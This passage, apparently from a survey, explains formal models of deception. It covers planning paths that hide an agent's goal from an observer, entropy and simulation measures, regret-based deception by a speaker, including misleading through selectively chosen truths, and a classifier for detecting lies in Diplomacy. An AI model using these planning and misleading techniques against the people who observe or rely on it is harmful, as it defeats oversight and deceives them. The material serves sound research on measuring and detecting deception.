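The bound is the smallest β over all the decoys. For the western decoy, β is (7 + 6 − 7) / 2 = 3, and for the northern one it is (7 + 7 − 8) / 2 = 3. The robbers can therefore hide their target only until they are three blocks away from it.

Masters and Sardina tested four strategies for planning a deceptive path on 50 problems from video game maps. Each problem had three false goals. All the strategies except decoy-first head for a "target node", a point at about distance β where the real goal is not yet the most probable. The percentages are the share of paths that were deceptive at each of two points on the way to the zone around the goal.

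| Strategy | Average cost | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest path, ignoring the observer | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Cheapest path through the target node | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| The same, avoiding all truthful points | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

The strategy that avoids truthful points was as deceptive as visiting a decoy. Its paths were only 15% longer than the shortest path, compared with 74% longer for the decoy, so deceptive paths need not be long or winding. Planning took much longer, mainly because the program calculated the probabilities as it went instead of in advance.

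The first row of the table also shows a weakness in Masters and Sardina's definition. A planner that ignored observers still produced paths that were deceptive halfway to the zone in 40% of problems. Its routes happened to suit several goals, as does the route of robbers who drive north first because they prefer that street. Neither case is deception on Carson's definition, since nobody intended a false belief. Masters and Sardina's definition even counts an agent that has not moved as deceptive, because all goals start out tied. Their measures are better understood as describing what a path reveals than whether the agent is deceiving anyone.

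### From travel costs to Q-values

Many agents do not have a map with a cost for each road, and their actions may have uncertain results. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, by Liu and colleagues, adapts the approach to MDPs. The observer has a set of candidate reward functions, one of them real, and knows the Q-function for each. It scores the behaviour o that it has seen so far under each candidate r by adding up Q-differences:

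Δ_r(o) = Σ [ Q_r(s, a) − max over a′ of Q_r(s, a′) ]

The sum runs over the observed pairs of state and action. Each term compares the value of the action taken with the value of the best action available. The total is 0 if the agent has behaved perfectly for reward r, and becomes more negative with every mistake. The observer then turns these scores into probabilities with a Boltzmann distribution, which gives exponentially less weight to candidates that explain the behaviour badly:

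P(r | o) = exp(Δ_r(o)) / Σ exp(Δ_r′(o))

The sum here runs over all the candidates r′. This version assumes equal priors. With unequal ones, the observer multiplies each exponential by its prior before dividing. (The formula in the paper multiplies by the prior after dividing, so its values do not add up to 1 without rescaling.)

In the robbers' city, with no discounting, driving a block towards a bank gives that bank a Q-difference of 0. Driving a block away from it gives a Q-difference of −2, because the robbers waste one block and need another to undo it. Suppose they drive two blocks north and then one block west. The first two blocks take them closer to all three banks, so each total stays at 0 and each bank has probability 1/3. The third takes them closer only to the western decoy, so the totals for the other two banks fall to −2. Since exp(0) = 1 and exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, the western decoy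 then has probability 1 / (1 + 0.135 + 0.135) ≈ 0.79, and the other two have about 0.11 each.

Masters and Sardina proposed Shannon entropy as the measure of dissimulation, and Liu and colleagues build on it. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H = −Σ P(r | o) log₂ P(r | o)

Entropy is 0 if the observer is certain. With three candidates, it is at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely. (Masters and Sardina's paper omits the minus sign from the formula, and Lewis and Miller restore it.) After the westward block, the western decoy contributes about 0.27 bits and the other two banks 0.34 each, for a total of 0.96. The next table adds a version in which the robbers turn east instead.

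| Path | Target | Western decoy | Northern decoy | Entropy | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, north | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 | 0 |
| North, north, west | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| North, north, east | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

Turning west and turning east give the same entropy, although the police are badly wrong in one case and nearly right in the other. Entropy depends only on how the probability is spread across the possible goals, not on which goal is real. An agent that maximises entropy will therefore avoid making an observer confident in a wrong goal, just as it avoids making the observer confident in the real one.

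Entropy can also be high even when a step is not deceptive under the definition. If the police give the target a probability of 0.4 and each of the two decoys 0.3, the step is truthful because the target has the highest probability, but the entropy is 1.57 bits, almost the maximum.

In this example, the Q-difference observer is the same as Masters and Sardina's. The Q-differences for each bank add up to −(distance driven + cost difference for that bank). The distance driven is the same for all three banks, so it cancels when the observer compares them. The two methods differ when future rewards are discounted or actions have random results. Cao and colleagues still describe the Q-difference observer in 2026, though they argue that concealment planned against a fixed observer fails against one that learns.

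### An ambiguous agent and an irrational one

Liu and colleagues propose two rules for choosing actions, both of which use Q-functions trained in advance for every candidate. These rules are simpler than putting entropy into the belief-induced reward L and solving the resulting MDP. They point out that the MDP's solution would be optimal only if the model matched the real observer's reasoning exactly.

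The ambiguity model works as follows:

- It discards any action that does not make progress towards the real reward.
- For each remaining action, it calculates what the observer's probabilities would be afterwards.
- It takes the action that leaves the highest entropy.

Without a further rule, the agent wastes time trying to keep every goal plausible. In one illustration, it zigzagged from left to right between the goals. The model therefore leaves a false goal out of the entropy calculation once continuing would no longer bring the agent closer to it. The agent first keeps all the goals plausible, then fewer, and finally heads for the real one.

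The irrationality model instead makes the behaviour hard to explain under any goal. Its irrationality measure is

IM(o) = 1 − max over r of Δ_r(o)

The maximum selects the candidate that best explains the behaviour. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of (1 − α) × Q + α × IM, where Q is the action's Q-value under the real reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The agent is honest at α = 0, and its behaviour becomes stranger as α increases.

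If the robbers drive one block north, IM is 1, because the move makes sense for all three banks. If they then drive back south, every Δ falls to −2 and IM rises to 3. The probabilities do not change, because the path is now an equally poor route to each bank. If they turned west instead, IM would stay at 1, because the whole path would make sense for the western decoy. The irrationality model therefore rewards pointless movement, while the ambiguity model rewards movement that serves several goals at once.

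Liu and colleagues compared both models with an honest agent in path-planning maps and in the game *Pac-Man*, using a naive goal-recognition program as the observer. The average simulation value was −0.24 for the honest agent, −0.16 for the ambiguity model, −0.13 for the irrationality model with α = 0.3, and −0.009 for a more irrational version. All three deceptive agents differed significantly from the honest one. But every average was negative, meaning that the observer still rated the real goal above the best false one on average. The deceptive agents reduced the observer's confidence more than they misled it. The most irrational agent also took much longer paths, some more than four times as long as the honest path.

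### Sixty-nine human observers

The same researchers then had 69 people recruited online estimate the agent's destination instead of the program. They ran four agents on each of 40 maps and stopped each path after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, which gave 480 pictures. Each participant saw 38 of these at random and estimated how likely each destination was, knowing that the agent might be hiding its destination.

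People judged the agent's goal less accurately than the program did, even when the agent was honest. After a quarter of the path, their accuracy was close to chance. The deceptive agents did better on maps with five goals than on maps with three. On the three-goal maps, participants who had seen 75% of the path were more accurate about the ambiguity model than about the honest agent, but the difference was under 3%, and Liu and colleagues attribute it mostly to noise.

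By the 75% mark, the program on average gave every agent's real goal a higher probability than any false one, but the human participants still favoured a false goal when watching the deceptive agents. Early on, they also favoured a false goal when watching the honest agent, which gave it a positive simulation value even though it drove straight to its goal. They presumably suspected a trick and discounted the obvious destination.

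The experiment shows that people find it hard to identify these agents' destinations, but it is less clear how much of that difficulty comes from the deceptive planning. The paper reports significance tests for the program's judgements but only averages for the human ones. The participants also earned just four dollars each and had little reason to think hard about any one picture.

### Deception when travel is uncertain

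In the ambiguity model, the agent chooses one action at a time, so it can miss a route that would look better as a whole. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021), the agent instead plans its whole policy at once, in an MDP where actions can have random results.

Their observer expects an agent heading for a goal to keep its travel costs low but to behave somewhat randomly. Formally, it expects the policy that minimises

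expected total of [ c(s, a) − α H(π(s)) ]

while reaching the goal with the highest possible probability. Here c is the cost of an action, and H is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s, rather than of the observer's beliefs. A small α means that the observer expects an efficient agent, and a large α means that it expects a nearly random one. (This α is unrelated to the weight in the irrationality model.)

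From this assumption, Savas and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the observer's probability that the agent is heading for G:

Pr(G | s₁, s) ∝ Pr(G) × exp(V_G(s) − V_G(s₁))

Here s₁ is the start state, s is the current state, and Pr(G) is the prior probability of G. V_G(s) is the value of being at s for an agent heading to G, with costs divided by α. The difference V_G(s) − V_G(s₁) measures how much closer the agent has come to G, so it corresponds to Masters and Sardina's cost difference with the sign reversed. The formula works well when chance has a limited effect on what the agent does.

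The agent then chooses the policy with the lowest expected total deception cost among those that reach the true goal with the highest possible probability. Savas and colleagues give two versions of this cost. For exaggeration, the cost of a state is 1 plus the probability of the true goal minus the probability of the most likely decoy. For ambiguity, it is the sum of the differences in probability between every pair of goals, counting each pair twice.

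These costs distinguish cases that entropy treats alike. When the police consider all three banks equally likely, the exaggeration cost is 1 and the ambiguity cost is 0. If they give the western decoy a probability of 0.79, the exaggeration cost falls to 0.32. If they give the target a probability of 0.79 instead, the exaggeration cost rises to 1.68. The ambiguity cost is 2.72 in both of these cases.

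Because the observer's probabilities depend only on the start and the current state, each state has a fixed penalty. The total penalty is the sum of each state's penalty times the expected number of visits to it. This sum is linear in the expected visits, so linear programming can find the best policy overall, not just the best among similar policies. A second linear program finds the quickest of the equally deceptive policies. The agent can also discount the penalty for states far from the start, which makes longer detours more attractive.

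In a small grid with two goals, the agent could mislead an observer who expected high efficiency just by leaving the routes that an efficient traveller would use. As α rose and the observer expected less efficiency, the agent had to go closer to the decoy to have the same effect. When α was 20 or more, the agent drove straight to its goal, because in this model an observer who expects random movement cannot be misled by the agent's route.

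Savas and colleagues tested their exaggerated paths on people in two studies. The first had 320 participants and used a 9 × 9 grid with two goals. It compared their paths with those from an algorithm in *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), which starts with a direct path and improves it in small steps. Participants guessed the wrong goal twice as often with Savas and colleagues' paths as with that algorithm's, and ten times as often as with the shortest path. A path that visited the decoy first misled participants about as often as Savas and colleagues' paths did.

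The second study had 240 participants and four possible goals. Savas and colleagues' paths deceived people significantly more often than the decoy-first path. They did not deceive people more often than Dragan and colleagues' algorithm when only the first guess counted, but they did when people could name two goals and counted as deceived only if both were wrong.

The victory over the decoy-first path is less impressive than it sounds, because the chosen decoy led the agent along the shortest route to the true goal. The comparison was in effect with an honest path. Neither study included Masters and Sardina's strategy of avoiding truthful points, which had matched the decoy-first strategy in their own tests at a much lower cost. The studies also left out ambiguous paths, so they don't show whether Savas and colleagues' version of ambiguity works on people.

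The last test used a road network of Manhattan with real data on driving speeds. The agent had to arrive within a time limit with probability at least 0.8. With 30 minutes, it took a shortest path to its goal, but with 40 minutes, it first crossed to the other side of the network as if heading for the decoy. An agent can therefore use this method to work out how much deception its time limit allows, whereas the weights 1 − α and α in the irrationality model don't translate directly into minutes or money.

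### Deception or privacy?

Robbers who drive four blocks north leave the police exactly as uncertain as they were at the start. The entropy is at its maximum, but the police believe nothing false. Researchers disagree about what to call this. *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of how agents can reveal or hide their intentions, notes that work on hiding goals is variously called privacy, deception and security. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes the opposite of legible motion as obfuscation or privacy, and distinguishes deception that maximises entropy from deception that makes a decoy goal look probable.

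The argument for calling it privacy depends on the difference between not knowing something and being wrong about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who does not know the capital of Estonia and someone who thinks it is Riga. The police are like the first person. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) defines concealment without mentioning false beliefs. In its definition, an agent hides its goal by following a plan that produces observations consistent with several goals.

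The case for calling hiding a goal deception rests on Chisholm and Feehan's view that keeping someone from the truth can be deception. They also counted making someone lose a true belief. Suppose the robbers drive two blocks north and one east, so that the police give the true target a probability of 0.79. If the robbers then drive one block west, the probability drops back to 0.33. The robbers have made the police much less confident in the right answer, which seems closer to deception than merely keeping quiet.

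People may also draw false conclusions from ambiguous behaviour. Dragan and colleagues define deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into believing that the robot is not heading for its actual goal. They showed 313 people part of a path that exaggerated towards the wrong object, switched between two objects, or stayed ambiguous. Exaggeration misled people the most, followed by ambiguity. Many viewers of the ambiguous path were unsure, as intended, but surprisingly many were confident that the robot was "clearly" going to one object, although it moved straight down the middle. An ambiguous path can therefore have high entropy for the model observer and still give people firm false beliefs.

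Lewis and Miller say that their agent deceives observers about its reward function to preserve privacy. Drawing on the philosopher John Danaher, they consider it worse to mislead people about the outside world than about the agent's own internal state, where they think the motive matters. This is a reasonable argument that hiding a goal can be acceptable, but it does not settle whether an uncertain observer has been deceived.

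Carson's definition of deception requires a false belief. A high entropy score alone cannot show that anyone holds one, so under this definition entropy measures privacy, and simulation comes closer to measuring deception. Claiming that an agent deceives in this sense therefore requires the simulation value as well. Chisholm and Feehan's broader definition would allow both as measures of deception.

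The difference also matters when the observer acts. Lewis and Miller tested agents against a pirate who heads for whichever goal seems most likely and tries to catch the agent there. In the grid-world version, the pirate caught an honest agent in 64.5% of runs and an agent using the ambiguity model, with Q-functions computed from a known map, in 57.1%. The improvement was smaller than they had expected. Some detours lowered the probability the pirate assigned to the real goal without changing which goal seemed most likely, so the pirate kept heading for the real goal while the agent lost time. In other runs the pirate did pursue a false goal, but that goal lay on the way to the real one.

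## Regret: deception as loss to the listener

Entropy and simulation measure what an observer believes, whether or not the observer acts on it. A false belief can also lead the observer to act badly, as when a house buyer wastes a trip. Abdulhai and colleagues, who introduced the house sale example in a 2024 paper, measure deception by the reward the listener loses. They define a speaker as deceptive if the listener would have done better without the conversation. They call this loss "regret", the usual term in decision theory for the gap between the reward an agent could have had and the reward it got.

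### The communication POMDP

Abdulhai and colleagues model the speaker's problem as a "communication POMDP". Its state has three parts:

- the state of the world, such as whether the house is good
- the listener's belief about the world
- the listener's model of the speaker, which is the policy that the listener assumes the speaker follows

Ornik and Topcu had already included the observer's belief in the state. The new element is the listener's model of the speaker, which determines how a message changes that belief. For example, a naive buyer assumes that sellers rarely praise bad houses, so praise raises the buyer's belief that a house is good from 0.3 to 0.89, and the buyer visits. A suspicious buyer with the same prior assumes that sellers praise every house, so the buyer's belief stays at 0.3 after the same praise, and the buyer doesn't visit.

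The speaker's actions are messages, and its observations are the listener's actions. After each message, the listener updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using its model of the speaker, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. The speaker has its own reward function, which can depend on the listener's response, so deceiving the listener can increase the speaker's reward.

The speaker generally cannot see the listener's belief or the listener's model of the speaker, but it can learn about them from what the listener does. Suppose the seller thinks the buyer is equally likely to be naive or suspicious. If the buyer stays home after hearing praise, the seller can conclude that the buyer is suspicious, because a naive buyer would have come. One response is enough here because the listener's belief fully determines its action. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a speaker may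 also assume the listener is naive, since people do not usually expect deception. They think this assumption can support reasonable conclusions about deception even if it is wrong.

### The formula and its sign

The definition compares two totals. One is the reward that the listener would earn by acting on its prior belief b₀ throughout. The other is the reward it earns by acting on the belief bₜ that it holds at each step t of the conversation:

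Regret(s) = Σ E[ r_L(s, a) | a chosen on b₀ ] − Σ E[ r_L(s, a) | a chosen on bₜ ]

Both sums run over the steps of the interaction, r_L is the listener's reward function, and s is the true state of the world. The speaker is deceptive if the regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative, and neutral if it is zero.

The formula above subtracts the reward after speaking from the prior reward, so positive regret counts as deceptive, as in the paper's text. The paper's printed formula reverses the subtraction, which gives a harmful conversation negative regret.

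In the house sale, the buyer stays home at the prior of 0.3 and gets 0. If the seller calls a bad house good, the buyer visits and gets −5, so regret is 0 − (−5) = 5. If the house is good, the buyer gets 10 after the same claim, so regret is 0 − 10 = −10.

Regret doesn't measure the buyer's disappointment. After the praise, the buyer expected a visit to be worth 8.36, but it was worth −5, a gap of 13.36. Regret is only 5, because the buyer would have had 0 without the seller.

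### Misleading truths and helpful falsehoods

The regret formula has no term for whether the seller's statement is true, so a true statement can have positive regret and a false one can have negative regret. Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) give an example of each.

Suppose the buyer needs many bedrooms. A visit is worth 10 if the house has them and −5 if it does not, and the buyer's prior that it does is 0.3. The buyer also thinks that 80% of houses with many bedrooms have many bathrooms, compared with 20% of other houses. The seller truthfully says that the house has many bathrooms. If the buyer fully trusts this, the probability of many bedrooms rises to

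0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

This is above one third, so the buyer visits. If the house has few bedrooms, regret is 5, exactly as for the outright lie.

Now suppose that a small house has many bedrooms, and the seller falsely says that it is big. If size indicates bedrooms as reliably as bathrooms did, the buyer's belief again rises to 0.63. The buyer visits, finds the bedrooms and gets 10. Regret is −10, so the seller was altruistic under this definition despite lying about the size.

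Both examples depend on the buyer inferring one feature from another. The 2025 paper notes that if features are independent and the buyer trusts the seller, more correct information always increases the buyer's expected reward. This is true only on average, so a seller who knows the house can still mislead the buyer by choosing which true facts to mention. Suppose a garage and a basement are worth 6 each to a buyer, a visit costs 8, and the buyer thinks each feature has an even chance of being there. The buyer expects a visit to be worth 3 + 3 − 8 = −2 and stays home. If the seller truthfully mentions the garage, the expected value rises to 6 + 3 − 8 = 1 and the buyer goes. If there is no basement, the buyer gets 6 − 8 = −2 instead of the 0 from staying home, so regret is 2.

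*On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) discusses a Kellogg's advertisement claiming that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The US Federal Trade Commission argued that the claim was misleading, though not literally false, because half of the children in the study had shown no increase. A parent who bought the cereal because of the claim and saw no benefit would have positive regret.

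Some lies cause the listener no regret. Suppose a more optimistic buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 that the house is good. A visit then seems worth 2.5, so this buyer would visit even without the lie. If the seller calls a bad house good, the buyer's belief rises to 0.95, but the buyer's action does not change. The buyer gets −5 with or without the lie.

| Seller's statement | Reward on the prior | Reward after speaking | Task regret |
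|---|---|---|---|
| "The house is good" (false) | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| "The house is good" (true) | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| "It has many bathrooms" (true, but few bedrooms) | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| "It is big" (false, but many bedrooms) | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| "The house is good" (false, to the optimistic buyer) | −5 | −5 | 0 |

### Choosing what the listener cares about

In the last row, regret is zero even though the seller lied, the buyer believed the lie, and the buyer lost 5. Abdulhai and colleagues address this by letting the analyst choose the listener's reward function. The formula gives task regret if that function is the "task reward", which covers the outcomes of the listener's actions, and belief regret if it rewards accurate beliefs.

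The 2024 paper does not specify how to score accuracy. One simple choice is the probability the listener assigns to the truth. For the buyer who starts at 0.3, the lie about a bad house lowers this probability from 0.7 to 0.11, so belief regret is 0.59. For the optimistic buyer, it falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so belief regret is 0.45. The formula's reward depends on the world and the listener's action, so using this score requires treating the belief as an action, such as stating a probability.

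One can also combine the two rewards. A husband's praise of an ugly dress may have negative task regret, because his wife enjoys the evening more, and positive belief regret, because she has a false belief. Whether the combined regret is positive depends on how the analyst weighs a pleasant evening against an accurate belief.

The name "regret" can also cause confusion. The 2025 paper attributes a measure called "deceptive regret" to the 2024 paper, but defines it as the average size of the change in the listener's beliefs after each statement, whether or not the beliefs improve. In one example, a buyer starts out believing that a house has five features, when it has only three. The seller answers every question honestly, and the buyer ends up with five correct beliefs. Because the buyer's beliefs changed so much, the seller's deceptive regret is 2, on a task where scores generally range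 from 0 to 2.5. Belief regret as defined in 2024 would be negative, because the buyer's two errors were corrected. Abdulhai and colleagues present the example as a failure of deceptive regret and propose a better measure, belief misalignment, which compares beliefs with the truth.

### What fifty people called deceptive

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether regret matches people's judgements of deception in a 2024 user study with 50 participants and three scenarios: a house sale, a consultation between a nutritionist and a patient, and small talk between two colleagues. Each participant rated how deceptive ten random interactions from each scenario were on a scale from 1 to 5, for 1,500 ratings in all. The formal model determined what the speaker would convey, and a language model turned it into natural sentences.

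The researchers then calculated the correlation between each measure and the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Measure | House sale | Nutrition | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task regret | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Belief regret | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Combined regret | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| LLaMa | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
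| Google Bard | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The combined measure did best in every scenario, but its weights came from a regression fitted to human ratings, and the paper reports no test on ratings that the regression had not used. On the data used for fitting, an ordinary regression on both kinds of regret cannot do worse than one on either kind alone, so the combined measure was almost certain to come first.

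Overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. With about 500 ratings per scenario, a regression with only two or three weights can fit little of the noise, so the rise from 0.25 to 0.37 in the nutrition scenario is probably real. However, the paper does not report how many weights there were or whether all three scenarios used the same ones. If each scenario needed its own weights, the study would not have found a single definition of deception that works in all of them.

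The comparison with the language models is weaker evidence because GPT-4 gave its ratings without any fitting to these participants, and all three language models date from 2023. The same formal model produced the speakers' behaviour and the regret scores, so the study does not show how well regret would work on conversations between real people.

Even the combined measure accounted for only about 49% of the variation in ratings for the house sale, 14% for nutrition and 23% for small talk, based on squaring the correlations. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that people's ratings are noisy when it is unclear how the listener interprets the speaker.

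Belief regret matched the ratings better than task regret in all three scenarios, and by a wide margin in the house sale. Participants seem to have cared more about whether the listener ended up with false beliefs than about what the listener lost. This fits the philosophers' definitions, which require a false belief but not harm.

### Is the prior the right baseline?

Regret depends on the baseline used for comparison. Abdulhai and colleagues use the listener's prior because they want to know whether the conversation left the listener worse off. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) argues against this baseline and compares each message with the others the speaker could have sent. A message is deceptive if another would have brought the listener's beliefs closer to the truth, and "damaging" if another would have led the listener to a better result.

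Sobel has two objections to using the prior as the baseline. A message can count as deceptive even if it had no influence, and a speaker may be unable to avoid deceiving. Both problems arise with a buyer who takes any call from a seller as a good sign and raises their belief that the house is good from 0.3 to 0.5 whatever the seller says. This buyer will visit a bad house even after hearing that it is bad, so regret is 5 for every possible message. On Sobel's definition the seller deceives nobody, because any other message would have left the buyer with the same belief.

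This buyer is irrational. The problem does not affect the naive listener in Abdulhai and colleagues' model, because that listener learns nothing from silence. A speaker can therefore always keep regret at zero by saying nothing.

The two baselines also give different results in more ordinary cases. In the next table, the loss against the best message is the reward the buyer would have earned after the most helpful message, minus the reward the buyer actually earned.

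| Case | Task regret | Loss against the best message | Belief regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad house, buyer at 0.3, seller says "good" | 5 | 5 | 0.59 |
| Good house, buyer at 0.3, seller is silent | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bad house, buyer at 0.5, seller says "good" | 0 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Bad house, buyer at 0.5, seller is silent | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Sobel's baseline handles the lie to the optimistic buyer sensibly, since the truth would have kept that buyer away. But it also counts silence about the same house as equally damaging, and a seller who is too modest to praise a good house as the most damaging of all. Sobel accepts that partial disclosure is deceptive when full disclosure was possible, even if it leaves the listener better informed than before. This standard is reasonable for a doctor or a paid adviser, who has a duty to inform, but demanding for everyone else.

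Belief regret keeps the prior as its baseline and is positive only in the two cases where the seller lied. For anyone who doubts that silence is deception, belief regret separates these four cases better than either measure of loss. But the FTC explicitly recognizes that omitting information can be deceptive, so it would not accept a measure that always gives silence a score of zero.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* uses neither baseline, and compares the victim's reward with what a more sophisticated reasoner would have earned by seeing through the bluff.

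Another difficulty is that Abdulhai and colleagues' formula scores the conversation as a whole. Suppose the seller truthfully says that a house is good but falsely adds that parking is free, and the buyer gets a fine that costs 2. The buyer ends up with 10 − 2 = 8 instead of 0, so regret is −8 and the seller counts as altruistic. The forum post *Formalizing Deception* proposes a closely related definition that avoids this. A set of observations is deceptive if Judy, an all-knowing observer who shares the listener's goal, would rather delete it from the listener's mind. In this example, Judy would delete only the remark about parking.

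Scoring statements separately is complicated because their effects can depend on each other. According to the post, two observations may each be deceptive alone but not together, and a set may be deceptive even though no smaller part of it is.

### Should bad luck count?

In the communication POMDP, the speaker knows the true state of the world, but real speakers often do not. Suppose a seller's survey indicates a 90% chance that the house is good, and the seller honestly tells the buyer that it is good. If the house turns out to be bad, regret is 5, the same as for a deliberate lie.

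Averaging the regret over the outcomes the speaker thought possible, given what they knew, avoids this. Given the survey, the seller's statement has an expected regret of 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 5 = −8.5, so the seller was trying to help and was unlucky. A commenter on *Formalizing Deception* similarly suggests judging deliberate deception by what the speaker predicts will happen to the listener, and treating misleading information as a separate subject.

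Averaging over the speaker's knowledge does not help a speaker who knows the truth but has misleading evidence. The forum post's main example is a police officer, Alice, who must decide whether to convict a suspect, Bob. She gets 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that Bob is guilty, so she would let him go. Bob is innocent, but he honestly admits that he was the last person seen with the victim. If Alice considers this three times as likely for a guilty suspect, her belief in his guilt rises to

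0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.67

She convicts him, and her regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. The definition therefore counts Bob as a deceiver, even though he told the truth against his own interest. The post acknowledges that such "inconvenient truths" can count as deceptive, but defends the definition by arguing that Alice cares more about deciding correctly than about having an accurate picture of the world. That gives Alice a good reason to want to measure her losses, but it doesn't justify calling Bob deceptive.

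Averaging regret over all states of the world instead creates the opposite problem. Suppose a seller praises every good house and one bad house in five, and the buyer knows this. After praise, the buyer believes the house is good with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.68, and so visits. Averaged over good and bad houses, regret is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.14 × 5 = −2.3, so the buyer gains on average from listening, even though regret is 5 each time the seller praises a bad house.

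Listeners who understand the speaker's policy could always ignore the speaker, so listening cannot leave them worse off on average. Sobel makes the same point about rational receivers, who know that the sender will sometimes mislead them but still do better than if they learned nothing. Averaging regret over states would therefore classify any speaker with a well-informed listener as harmless, including one who lies regularly. To identify particular lies, regret has to be calculated for the actual state, but it will then also flag some honest speakers whose listeners happen to end up worse off.

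### Can deception be harmless?

Abdulhai and colleagues admit that it may seem strange to equate deception with a loss of reward. Sobel defines lying in terms of what a statement means, deception in terms of the listener's beliefs, and damage in terms of the listener's payoff, so deception can harm the listener but does not have to. In one of Sobel's examples, a doctor withholds details of a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient pain. The patient's beliefs are less accurate as a result, but the patient may be better off.

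The FTC treats a practice as deceptive only if it has a material impact on the consumer, and Sobel considers this sensible for an agency whose job is to protect consumers. Task regret is similarly suited to protecting listeners from harm, but less suited to determining whether a speaker is honest.

Sobel's results also show why harmlessness is hard to establish. If there are only two possible states, such as a good and a bad house, moving a belief away from the truth never helps a listener who acts optimally on it, and it harms some listeners. With more states, this holds only if the belief moves directly away from the truth. Whether a particular listener is harmed depends on the decision they face. The lie to the optimistic buyer does no damage while the only choice is whether to visit. If the buyer later has to decide how much to offer, a belief of 0.95 instead of 0.5 could be expensive,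 unless the visit has revealed the truth. The sum in the regret formula includes such later decisions only if the analyst puts them in the model.

A further objection is that people may not want to be lied to even when the lie helps them. Another commenter on *Formalizing Deception* imagines Alice, who wrongly believes that an invisible dragon lives in her garage. Bob falsely tells her that dragons cannot stand the smell of motor oil. She remembers the oil on the garage floor and stops believing in the dragon. Bob's lie has corrected her belief about the dragon, but Alice might still object to being lied to, and the post's definition gives her no way to express that preference.

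Abdulhai and colleagues could reply that Alice's reward function should include a penalty for hearing lies. But the analyst would then need to identify lies independently, and they would count as deceptive because of the penalty, not the regret calculation. Because the reward function is flexible, the definition is easy to fit to people's judgements and hard to prove wrong. The 2024 paper leaves open whether it is deceptive to make a listener's beliefs slightly worse overall but better on the points that matter for the task. The falsehood about the size of the house is an example, and whether it counts as deceptive again depends on the weights.

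### Scoring promises in *Diplomacy*

The payoffs in the house sale are known, but in a more complicated setting one has to estimate how much a listener loses by holding a false belief. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang et al., 2025) does this for *Diplomacy*, a game in which players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. The paper uses the value function of Meta's program CICERO, which estimates each player's future reward from all the players' moves.

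In the proposals they study, one player asks another to make a certain move and promises a move in return. The proposer may really be planning a betrayal. The study calculates three values, where V is the recipient's estimated reward and P is the proposer's:

- **Bait** = V(requested move, promised move) − V(recipient's own plan, promised move). This is what the recipient seems to gain by agreeing.
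- **Switch** = V(requested move, promised move) − V(requested move, betrayal). This is what the recipient loses if the proposer breaks the promise.
- **Edge** = P(requested move, betrayal) − P(recipient's own plan, betrayal). This is what the proposer gains if the recipient falls for it.

In one example, Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia and promises to stay put, but plans to attack Trieste. The bait is 0.054, the switch is 0.102 and the edge is 0.011.

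None of these is regret, which would be V(recipient's own plan, betrayal) − V(requested move, betrayal). In the house sale, if "the house is good" is treated as the promise, the bait is 10 − 0 = 10, the switch is 10 − (−5) = 15, and regret is 0 − (−5) = 5. The switch and regret both subtract the actual result, but the switch subtracts it from what was promised and regret from what the buyer would have had anyway.

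A program first translates the message into a formal list of moves. A small neural network then combines the three values with a numerical summary of the text to estimate the probability of deception. It learned to do this from games in which the players had marked their own lies.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that it flagged.

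| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wongkamjan and colleagues' classifier | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| The same, with hand-corrected lists of moves | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| The same, only on messages that propose moves | 0.868 | 0.413 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Human players | 0.252 | 0.203 |

The classifier caught 19 lies and raised one false alarm. Llama caught more than twice as many lies but flagged nearly half of all messages, which would make its warnings useless during a game. Human players did badly on both measures.

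The precision of 0.950 is based on only 20 flagged messages. On a larger collection of games between people and CICERO, reviewers compared the flagged promises with the moves players then made, and precision was 0.727. The main comparisons do not include the same classifier without bait, switch and edge, so it is unclear how much the classifier learned from these values rather than from the wording of the messages.

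Of the 61 lies that the method failed to flag, 41 contained no proposal that the program could turn into moves, so the value function had nothing to score. In the single false alarm, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre and kept the promise, even though it could have made a short-term gain by breaking it.

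## Belief error: deception as distance from the truth

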